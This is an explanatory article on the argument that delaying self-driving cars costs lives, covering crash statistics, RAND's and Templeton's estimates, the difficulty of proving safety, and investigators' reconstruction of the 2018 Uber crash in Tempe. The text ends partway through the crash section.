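# The "delay costs lives" argument and safety culture in self-driving car programs

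## What is the argument that delaying self-driving cars costs lives?

Since at least the mid-2010s, companies that build self-driving cars, and many officials who oversee them, have defended fast development on public health grounds. Human drivers kill a great many people. The companies and officials argue that computers would kill fewer, so every year of delay leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented.

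This lives-saved argument mainly shifts the burden of proof. Normally a company has to justify exposing the public to an unproven machine. Anyone who accepts the argument has to justify caution as well, because caution also has victims, even if nobody can name them.

### The death toll

In the United States, 39,254 people died in road crashes in 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, estimates that 36,640 died in 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is about 100 deaths a day, or one for roughly every 91 million miles of driving. Deaths per mile is the simplest human baseline, the crash rate of human drivers against which researchers compare self-driving cars. NHTSA's latest estimate, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*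 (2026), is 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, 2.5 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025.

Worldwide, 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The death rate per person has fallen by 21 percent since 2011. But the number of deaths has fallen by 9 percent, according to *WHO new data* (2026), from the road safety charity iRAP.

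Advocates usually quote the worldwide number of road deaths, but the United States accounts for only about 3 percent of them. Low- and middle-income countries account for 92 percent, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), and Uber and Waymo did not set out to run robot taxis there. More than half of the people killed worldwide were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. A self-driving car might well spare a pedestrian whom a human driver would have hit, but it would not help a motorcyclist who skids off a road alone.

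Road deaths also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to automation. US deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to 43,230 in 2021 and then fell by more than 6,000, while self-driving cars drove a tiny share of the country's miles. Any estimate of how many deaths delay would cause is therefore partly a guess about how dangerous human driving will be in ten or thirty years.

### The four premises

The argument starts from the premise that human drivers cause most crashes. Raffi Krikorian, who ran engineering for Uber's self-driving program, gave the company's version in Popular Science's *Pitt Stop* in 2016, saying that over a million people die in car accidents each year and "Ninety percent of those are from human error." Elon Musk of Tesla and Travis Kalanick, then the head of Uber, also made the safety argument publicly.

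Advocates then assume that machines will become safer than people, since a computer does not drink, text or fall asleep. This assumption was a forecast. David Groves and Nidhi Kalra, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, supported early introduction in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), but acknowledged there that nobody had an accepted method for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver.

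The argument also assumes that self-driving cars improve by driving on public roads. Engineers train the software on situations the cars meet, so more miles in more places and kinds of weather should speed up progress. They can also use one car's mistake to improve the whole fleet, whereas each new human driver has to learn from scratch. Much of the argument's force comes from this assumption. If engineers can't perfect the cars on private tracks and in simulation, holding them back from public roads also slows the improvement that cautious companies are waiting for.

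But the premise supports more driving, and doesn't show which safeguards a company should drop. Engineers collect the same data from a mile with two people watching the car as from a mile with one, and the second person mostly costs money.

Lastly, launching self-driving cars later would delay their mass use. Drivers replace their cars slowly, so a new technology takes decades to spread. If self-driving cars halved US road deaths once everyone used them, they would save about 18,000 lives a year at the 2025 toll. Postponing their launch by one year would lead to almost no extra deaths in that first year, when only a few would have been on the road. Most of the extra deaths would come decades later, because the full benefit would arrive a year late. RAND estimated that waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to hundreds of thousands of extra deaths.

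The same reasoning can favour caution. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash "could grind the industry to a halt," and that this might cause the greatest loss of life. Someone who wants to save the most lives therefore has a reason to avoid an early, preventable death in a test program, beyond saving that person's life.

### Where the "94 percent" comes from

In American debate, the premise about human error usually came with a figure of 94 percent, taken from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. Between July 2005 and December 2007, NHTSA researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene and weighted them to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally picked one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment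 in 2 percent, and could not determine it in the rest.

A critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain. If a driver turning left across a fast road at a junction without a signal misjudges the gap, the researchers would record a decision error by the driver. A traffic light or a lower speed limit might also have prevented the crash, but the 94 percent figure would not reflect either. Santokh Singh, the statistician who wrote NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. He repeated the warning several times in the 2018 edition and described the survey's limits. The researchers left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., and they did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they would have missed many hidden mechanical faults.

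A second problem is that, even if every one of those drivers had been wholly to blame, replacing the driver prevents a crash only if the machine handles the same moment better and adds no new mistakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested this using the case files of the same survey and published the result in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). Its researchers imagined that every vehicle drove itself with sensors that never failed. They assumed that such vehicles would avoid crashes due only to errors of perception, 23 percent of the total, and crashes involving a driver who was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep, another 10 percent. The other two-thirds involved things like misjudging what someone else would do, or driving too fast. Self-driving vehicles might still have those crashes if they took the same risks as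 people.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected to the IIHS estimate that self-driving cars would prevent about a third of crashes. According to Fudzilla, the group said the survey data implied that 72 percent of crashes were avoidable if the cars also obeyed speed limits and traffic laws. The objection is partly fair, and the IIHS had itself written that cars programmed to put safety ahead of speed and convenience could do better than a third. Which estimate is closer depends on whether companies will build cars that stay slow when the passenger is in a hurry, and past crash data can't show that. Both estimates also date from before any company had driven enough miles without a human driver to check them.

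Officials kept citing the 94 percent figure for years despite all of this. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao cited it on television in January 2018, according to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020). NHTSA's website said the life-saving potential of automated vehicles was "rooted in one critical and tragic fact," the 94 percent, in a passage quoted by Vice. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy called NHTSA's continuing use of the number "dangerous," according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. She said in Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) that once NHTSA had put the figure on its automated vehicles page, the industry used it to claim that "Our car will just fix it." NHTSA removed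 the figure within days of her criticism.

### Regulators made the argument too

Government officials also promoted the lives-saved argument. Mark Rosekind, who ran NHTSA in 2016, made it as forcefully as anyone in the industry. On July 20 of that year, he told a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco that his agency was enthusiastic because of two numbers: 35,200, the estimated US road deaths in 2015, and 94, the percentage of crashes attributed to human choices. If there were a way to account for all those choices, he said, the country could potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes. Singh's warning against reading the 94 percent figure that way had been in print for 17 months.

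In NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), Rosekind said that regulators had to keep new technology from adding new risks, but they could not "stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." He then asked, "How many lives might we be losing while we wait?"

Only weeks before Rosekind's remarks, the public had learned of a death in a Tesla driving on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance feature. Rosekind declined to discuss open investigations and promised that the agency would use its powers when things went wrong. He also said that "no one incident" would derail its pursuit of lifesaving technology. Jalopnik's *Feds On Self-Driving Cars* (2016) summed up the federal attitude as "meh."

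In the speech, Rosekind also said that "equivalency is not good enough" and that automated cars needed to be much safer than human drivers. A month earlier, at a conference that Bloomberg (2016) covered, he had set the minimum at "two times better." So the head of the agency opposed both waiting for perfection and accepting a car that was only as good as a person. RAND's 2017 article treated the speech unfairly when it quoted his line about waiting in support of introducing cars that were just better than human drivers and left out his threshold.

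By November, Rosekind (2016) was describing the 94 percent as the "untold potential" of automation in testimony to Congress, and speaking of cars that might eliminate traffic deaths.

### The terms and the companies

An automated driving system is hardware and software meant to do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, such as on roads the company has mapped in advance. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human must watch at all times and is still the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance stops at Level 2, and automated driving systems begin at Level 3.

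Testing means running an unproven system to improve it, while deployment means offering a system to the public as ready for use. The premise that cars improve by driving blurs this distinction, because it implies that a company is still learning, and so in a sense still testing, after it starts serving customers. Much of the driving in both stages happens on public streets, among people who never agreed to take part.

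During testing a company usually puts a safety driver in the car, a paid employee or contractor who watches it drive and takes over when needed. The NTSB's term is "vehicle operator." A disengagement is a moment when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. (The NTSB also writes of an operator's "disengagement" when it means drifting attention, which is nearly the opposite.)

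People find it hard to keep paying attention to a machine that rarely fails, a problem investigators call automation complacency. This complicates efforts to improve self-driving cars by driving them on the road, because each improvement gives the safety driver less to do and makes the next failure easier to miss. Careful companies therefore add safety redundancy, which means extra layers of protection that still work when another fails, such as a second person in the car or a separate automatic braking system.

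Whether a company takes such steps depends on its safety culture. In its report on Uber's fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB defined safety culture as the "individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes, and competencies" that reflect how an organisation approaches safety management. The board noted that no single definition exists and pointed to a similar one that British nuclear safety advisers proposed in 1993. It also looked for things an investigator can check: written safety policies, procedures for finding and controlling risks, regular tests of whether those controls work, and staff training.

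Four companies matter most here. Uber, the ride-hailing company, tested self-driving cars through its Advanced Technologies Group. In March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Tesla, the electric carmaker, sells driver assistance to its customers and has long promised them full self-driving. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until a serious crash there in October 2023. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several US cities.

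### Motive, justification or excuse

People at these companies could have used the lives-saved argument in different ways that are easy to confuse. Some may have sincerely believed it and worked faster because of it. The best evidence of that would be private emails in which managers took lives into account, or decisions that gave up revenue to make the cars safer.

Others may have used the argument to publicly justify a pace they had chosen for other reasons, such as fear of a rival. In that case, it would appear in speeches, interviews and testimony but rarely in the company's own files. The public record alone often isn't enough to tell whether people believed the argument or only used it as a justification. The journalist who interviewed Krikorian in 2016 named Google, Apple and Lyft as competitors and asked whether Uber was building driverless cars to avoid being left behind. Krikorian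 answered with the number of people who die on the roads, which is consistent with either explanation.

The most serious possibility is that managers used the argument to discount warnings. For example, an employee might report that the cars are not ready, or that safety drivers are looking at their phones, and be told that stopping would lead to more deaths than carrying on. Only this use would tie the argument directly to a crash, and it should leave a dated warning and a reply in the company's files. If the reply is about a budget or a deadline, that is the better explanation for why the warning was discounted, whatever executives were telling the public at the time.

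## How many lives would delay cost, and what do the estimates assume?

Estimates of the lives lost to delay all start from the product of three numbers: the road deaths expected in a year without self-driving cars, the share of miles the cars take over, and how much safer they are per mile than the drivers they replace.

lives saved per year = annual deaths × share of miles replaced × safety gain

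Suppose 40,000 Americans would die in crashes each year without self-driving cars, close to the recent toll. If self-driving cars take over 1 percent of the miles and are 10 percent safer than human drivers, they save 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 40 lives a year. If they take over 50 percent of the miles and are 80 percent safer, they save 40,000 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 16,000. The safety gain is eight times larger in the second case and the share of miles is fifty times larger, so most of the difference comes from how much people use the cars.

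The same formula can be used to estimate the lives lost to a short delay. Suppose the number of lives saved each year grows from 40 in the first year to 16,000 in the thirtieth. If the launch slips by a year, the thirty-year period includes only the first 29 years of savings, so 16,000 fewer lives are saved.

The calculation assumes that a late launch shifts the growth curve without changing its shape. It also assumes that the replaced miles are as dangerous as the average mile, that people don't travel more once a computer does the driving, and that human drivers don't get safer in the meantime.

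### RAND's 500 scenarios

The best-known estimate comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Kalra and Groves published in November 2017. It is based on three possible rules, which would let companies sell self-driving cars to the public once the cars are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves write that some people might consider the two stricter levels nearly perfect.

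Comparing the rules required assumptions about decades of future driving. In the model described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the user supplies these assumptions: how fast total driving grows, how quickly ordinary cars become safer, when self-driving cars arrive and how far they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later on, and whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold. The model then calculates the deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves stated that it does not predict adoption or improvement.

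*Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (Canadian Underwriter, 2017) reports results for 500 combinations of assumptions. Over 15 years, the 10 percent rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of them. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in all of them, in many cases by more than half a million.

Kalra and Groves chose the scenarios, so "every one" means only that they found no counterexample within the range they thought reasonable. It is not a probability. They did find that waiting led to few or no extra deaths when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but RAND called those conditions implausible. A reader who thinks companies can make the cars much safer through simulation and small test fleets will therefore see much less harm in waiting.

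RAND illustrated the gap with two of the 500 futures. In the first, Americans can buy a self-driving car in 2020 that is 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 percent safer by 2035, cover 80 percent of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which reach the market in 2040, cover 80 percent of miles after 30 years, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

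The difference is 520,000 lives for a delay of 20 years, or 26,000 for each year. Early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040, so the faster learning that advocates stress probably accounts for a small part of the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from adoption starting two decades earlier. No company was selling such a car in 2020, so the early-release scenario was out of date within three years.

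Kalra did not want regulators to apply the 10 percent rule as it stood. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because of how the public would likely react to crashes. People who quote the half-million figure usually leave this out.

Before the model existed, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had similarly argued that it was sensible to allow the cars once they were judged safer than the average human driver. The model quantified that view and showed how well it held up under different assumptions, but those assumptions remain guesses. In an article by Mozes (2017), an official of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative." The page for RAND's online scenario tool, *Enemy of Good* (2017), similarly called the forces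 involved "deeply uncertain."

RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and had worked as a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which it funded from gifts and its own income.

### Templeton's case for taking risks in testing

RAND compared dates on which companies might start selling self-driving cars. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who has written about these cars for years, extended the argument to the earlier testing stage in a Brad Ideas blog post, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. The post drew its first comments in December 2018, nine months after the Tempe crash.

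Templeton estimated that a one-year delay would cause 10,000 to 20,000 extra deaths in the United States and 300,000 to a million worldwide. The American range fits the simple formula, which gives 16,000 deaths if self-driving cars cover half the miles and cut the death rate per mile by 80 percent. The top of the worldwide range is much harder to defend, because the cars would have to prevent most of the world's road deaths, including those on roads where nobody plans to run them.

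He described development in five stages: tests away from the public, tests on public roads with safety drivers, a small launch without them, roughly exponential growth, and saturation. If use starts at 0.25 percent of its eventual level and doubles every year, it reaches saturation in nine or ten years. If it starts a year later, it reaches saturation about a year later. He thought the delay might shrink slightly, but saw no reason to expect cars launched later to catch up completely.

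Templeton took a step that RAND did not, weighing the deaths from risky testing against the lives saved by having a mature car sooner. The deaths would come early, when the cars drive few miles, and the benefit later, when they drive far more. Templeton imagined a test car 80 times as dangerous as a human driver, with one death per million miles, which would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. A mature car with one death per 500 million miles would kill 2,000 people over a trillion miles, about a third of what Americans drive in a year. Human drivers would kill 12,500 over the same distance. Each year by which reckless testing brought the mature car forward would therefore save 10,500 lives.

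On these figures, the mature cars save about 29 lives a day, so the 100 deaths in testing equal about three and a half days of delay. If one accepts this arithmetic, deaths during testing have little effect on the total number of lives saved or lost, which depends almost entirely on whether testing changes the date of mass use.

Templeton wrote that a pure utilitarian would back anything that speeds the development of self-driving cars, unless the bad publicity slows progress more. But people judge harm they cause differently from harm they fail to prevent, and he accepted that they would not tolerate pointless recklessness. He instead favored "aggressive development with reasonable prudence." He wrote that companies should take risks that are likely to speed development, avoid needless ones, spend money on safety where it does not slow them down, and do as much as they can on test tracks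 and in simulation. They should also give special attention to road users outside the car.

Applying the standard to real companies, he thought Waymo had probably been too cautious. Although he made the most aggressive version of the argument, he also thought Uber had not been prudent enough in its testing, because it "tried to save money on safety drivers and it came at great cost."

He also listed what could undo his reasoning. If nobody ever builds a car safer than a human driver, the deaths in testing will have saved no one. This possibility matters less to his total than one might expect, since 100 deaths are worth risking for a 1 percent chance of saving 10,500 people in each of many later years. It matters much more to anyone who doubts that reckless testing speeds development, because then no saved lives offset the deaths.

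Readers attacked the argument in the comments, and one objected that killing innocent people for the greater good is wrong however many lives it saves. Templeton replied that developers do not intend to kill anyone, and that people routinely impose risks on strangers for trivial reasons, such as when they drive to a party in bad weather. He added that American truck drivers kill about 4,000 people a year so that customers can have faster shipping. The reader answered that the law already forbids risks above a certain level, such as drunk driving, and that a test car should have to meet the same limit.

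The same reader argued that the first self-driving cars would be taxis and would mostly replace taxi drivers, who are probably drunk less often than the average driver at night. If so, the early cars would replace some of the safer miles on the road, and the saving would be smaller than the formula suggests. Templeton did not fully answer this point, and neither of them had crash data for taxi drivers.

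### How many miles would prove a car is safe?

Both versions of the argument depend on how safe the cars are, which is very hard to measure in advance. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a company would have to drive its cars to show how safe they are.

Their simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Let F be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles in a row without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Now suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If they would get through n miles without a death only 5 percent of the time, a clean record over that distance gives 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as people. So set Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

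n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The top of the fraction is about −3. F is so small that the bottom is almost exactly −F, so the answer is about 3 divided by the fatality rate. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

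That test requires the fewest miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a company would need to drive to estimate its rate to within 20 percent, and to show that its cars are 20 percent better than human drivers. All the figures use 95 percent confidence, and the last row also assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
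|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| 20 percent better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Because deaths are rare, companies can measure injuries and minor crashes far sooner than deaths. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers rest mostly on injury crashes. Using them to estimate lives saved requires the further assumption that deaths fall in proportion to injuries.

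Small improvements need the most miles, which is awkward for RAND's 2017 recommendation. The same formula shows that a company would have to drive about 51 billion miles to demonstrate that its cars cause 10 percent fewer deaths. The 100-car fleet would take more than 2,000 years. Counting injuries instead would still take more than 700 million miles. A regulator therefore could not enforce the 10 percent rule by looking at a test fleet's record before the cars went on sale. It would have to rely on other evidence, and nobody had agreed on what that should be. Federal vehicle safety standards did not help, because they did not address automated driving systems, according to Fraade-Blanar, in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*

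Even these distances are underestimates. Engineers change the software during testing, so the early miles measure the safety of an older version. The human death rate also changes. Americans had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 rate. And a company that drives mostly on quiet, dry, well-marked roads will build up a clean record that is little evidence of how its cars would handle a city centre in the rain.

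People drew opposite lessons from RAND's result. Two weeks before the Tempe crash, Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* (2018) used it to argue against the precautionary principle, on the grounds that waiting decades for proof of safety would mean decades with nearly 40,000 American road deaths a year. According to Templeton, others concluded that companies should not launch until someone had found a better way to prove safety. He thought RAND was wrong that proof needed billions of miles, and wanted companies to be free to launch "probably safe" cars if they accepted the liability.

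Kalra and Paddock recommended better testing methods, small pilot programs before mass use, and rules that regulators would revise on a schedule as evidence came in. Given their finding, it is unreasonable to require certainty before a launch. But the difficulty of proving that a car is safe is not evidence that it is safe, and the Techdirt argument works only if the cars are safer drivers than the people they would replace.

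### Does the estimate apply to test cars?

In every RAND scenario, the cars on sale are already at least 10 percent safer than the average driver. Nobody knows whether a test car is that safe, so it carries a safety driver. RAND's half-million figure compares selling good cars early with selling excellent cars late, so it can't justify a road test, a decision to keep testing after a warning, or the use of one safety driver instead of two. Companies including Cruise cited the figure anyway.

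Templeton's arithmetic applies to test cars only if we also assume that taking more risk speeds up development. His own examples give that assumption little support. By his account, Waymo had driven 10 million miles with one minor at-fault crash and was close to launching, while Uber had killed someone after far fewer miles and had stopped testing, so the careful company was ahead. Templeton would reply that Waymo had a great deal of money and might have gone faster still with more risk, which is possible but can't be tested.

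Supporters, including Kalra and Templeton, also compare the cars to teenagers. We let new drivers on the road although they crash more than other people, because they can't become good drivers any other way. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gave the best answer to this comparison. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he asks readers to imagine a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Teenagers are a small share of today's drivers, they mature within a few years, and older drivers often compensate for their mistakes. A whole fleet with a teenager's judgment could make the roads more dangerous for as long as its software took to improve.

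### What caution costs, and what a crash costs

If the number of lives saved depends almost entirely on when self-driving cars come into mass use, a crash that turns the public against them could lead to many more deaths. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves said that if people were not ready for deaths involving self-driving cars, "Maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years." The delay between RAND's two illustrated futures is also 20 years, so by RAND's numbers a backlash that bad would lead to about 520,000 additional deaths, as many as waiting for nearly perfect cars.

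The model has no separate input for public reaction, so the headline result leaves out this danger unless a user builds it into the adoption curve. It is unclear how likely the danger is. Templeton pointed out that several people had died while using Tesla's Autopilot without visibly affecting the company's sales, but Uber had to shut down its testing after one death. He expected the public to react most strongly when the victim was a pedestrian, especially a child, and when the crash looked preventable.

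This reply has a disturbing side because it values a victim's life mainly for the publicity that follows the death. A manager who took it literally would have reason to hide crashes as well as prevent them. Templeton himself called the reasoning cold.

Many precautions, such as a second person in the test car or an automatic alert when a safety driver looks away, cause almost no delay, so the lives-saved argument gives no reason to refuse them. A company that refuses them needs another reason, usually money.

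Spending on precautions can still cause delay, though. A company with a fixed budget that pays two people per car may run fewer cars and collect fewer miles. Templeton worried that expensive safety requirements would leave development to a few very rich companies and slow the whole field. A limited budget is a fair defence for a small start-up, but a weaker one for a large company that could afford the second salary and chose to spend the money on expansion. In either case, anyone who uses the argument should be able to say how many days of delay the precaution would cause and how many lives mass use would have saved in that time. The published arguments rarely include these estimates.

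### Other ways to save the same lives

Advocates usually compare a future with self-driving cars to one in which human driving carries on as before. Diane Bailey and Ingrid Erickson, who study technology and work, objected in *Selling AI* (2019) that governments already know how to cut road deaths, and that the promise of self-driving cars draws attention away from those methods.

Bailey and Erickson challenged the claim that self-driving cars could save 1.25 million lives a year, the number of people then killed annually on the world's roads. In 2018, John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, predicted a reduction of that size. The claim assumes that the cars would work everywhere. Bailey and Erickson quoted the chairman of India's largest carmaker, who doubted that any such technology could work where drivers ignored the rules. Travis Kalanick of Uber had said India was the last place one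 would want to develop the cars.

Their alternative is the Safe System approach, which began in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia in the 1990s. Its planners accept that drivers make mistakes and redesign roads so that the mistakes kill fewer people. Roundabouts slow traffic and turn side-on collisions into glancing ones. Barriers stop cars from crossing into oncoming traffic or hitting trees. Minnesota, an early American adopter, cut its road deaths by 40 percent over ten years. A World Resources Institute study of 53 countries between 1994 and 2015 found that those using the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines.

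The comparison between countries suggests that the approach contributed to the decline, but it can't show how much. Countries that adopt it are often rich, with good hospitals and newer cars, and governments that redesign their roads probably also enforce their speed limits. Bailey and Erickson showed that advocates talked a great deal about self-driving cars, but not that any road program lost money as a result.

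Still, making roads and ordinary cars safer would reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If these improvements cut annual US deaths from 40,000 to 20,000, self-driving cars that drove half the miles with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile would save 8,000 lives a year instead of 16,000. Automatic braking and lane-keeping in human-driven cars have the same effect, as Templeton acknowledged.

Governments can pursue self-driving cars and other safety measures together. RAND's *The Road to Zero*, a plan for ending US road deaths by 2050, combines slower road designs, better trauma care and widespread self-driving cars. It is therefore poor support for Bailey and Erickson's suggestion that the country could get close to zero deaths without AI. But RAND expected people still to be driving in 2050 and self-driving cars to take decades to spread. Forecasts of faster adoption deserve some suspicion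 because most of the optimistic ones come from people with a financial interest, according to the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*. Better road design would protect people during the decades when self-driving cars are still rare.

### Who bears the risk

Total deaths can fall while some people become less safe. Koopman asked readers to imagine that self-driving cars replaced every human driver and annual US deaths fell from 40,000 to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims were children in marked school crossings, hit by speeding cars that had run red lights. By the formula, this would be a success that saves 30,000 lives a year, but hardly anyone would accept it.

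In his less extreme example, which is closer to a real possibility, robot taxis become perfectly safe for their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 American pedestrians died in 2022, so roughly 22,500 would die each year, though total deaths would still be far below 40,000. Passengers, who would tend to be wealthier, would benefit, while more pedestrians would die. Koopman stressed that both cases were hypothetical and that he did not expect the first to happen.

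Testing makes the same problem more acute. People who try a new drug usually accept the risk because they hope to benefit, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car hasn't agreed to any risk. Templeton recognised this and replied that many of the people the cars would eventually save are also pedestrians. That is a good answer if the cars protect pedestrians as well as passengers. But it doesn't help the person a test car hits, and a company can't know in advance that pedestrians will benefit.

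Koopman also pointed out that deaths per mile can fall while deaths per person rise. If self-driving cars are 10 percent safer per mile but their passengers travel more than about 11 percent farther, total deaths rise. The same could happen if the cars drew passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. RAND's model lets users increase the amount of travel, but the short formula leaves out any extra travel.

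He proposed a set of minimum standards and held that the cars must meet every one, however well they did on the others. They should be no worse than comparable human-driven cars overall, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, obey traffic law except where a reasonable driver would depart from it, and avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would. Once the cars met all the standards, he saw no reason to hold them back until they were perfect, and on this he agreed with Kalra and Groves. But he wrote in 2026 that no company had yet driven enough to support a credible conclusion about deaths, so even the first standard remained unproven for fatal crashes.

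## What happened in Tempe, and what did investigators find?

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. Hers was the first death in a collision with a self-driving test car, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had fitted the Volvo with its own sensors and software. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB investigated for 20 months and could reconstruct the crash almost moment by moment because the car had recorded its software's output and its driver's face.

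### The last six seconds

The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, just under the speed limit. The road was dry and street lights lit it. Herzberg set out from the median, on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. Signs there prohibited crossing, although a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. (The city later replaced it with rocks.)

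The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. With hard braking, the Volvo could have stopped from that speed in about 70 feet. The table shows the software's output from then on, using the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
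| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, beside the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, several times each | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the Volvo's path |

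The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its repeated changes of classification mattered as much as the wrong classifications. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car.

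At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed from about 45 mph mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

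### The protections Uber left out

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. If it had recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and kept that classification, it could have projected her path from her walking speed, but it did not generally assume that a person standing at the edge of a road might want to cross. This was a strange omission for a company testing in a city, especially since Uber trained its safety drivers to handle jaywalkers on a closed course, using motorised dummies. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the drivers told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers.

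Uber's braking rules were a separate weakness. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to check whether the hazard was real or for the safety driver to take over. Uber said it did this because the software raised false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's self-driving test cars had between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber, though the NTSB did not link those collisions to false alarms.

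The one-second pause became the best-known detail of the crash, but it probably mattered less than Uber's limits on braking. The software could increase braking by only 5 metres per second cubed, so it needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 metres per second squared. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Even with no pause, it could have cut the car's speed by only about 8 mph.

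The pause also did harm because Uber's design relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the software didn't warn Vasquez until the end of it.

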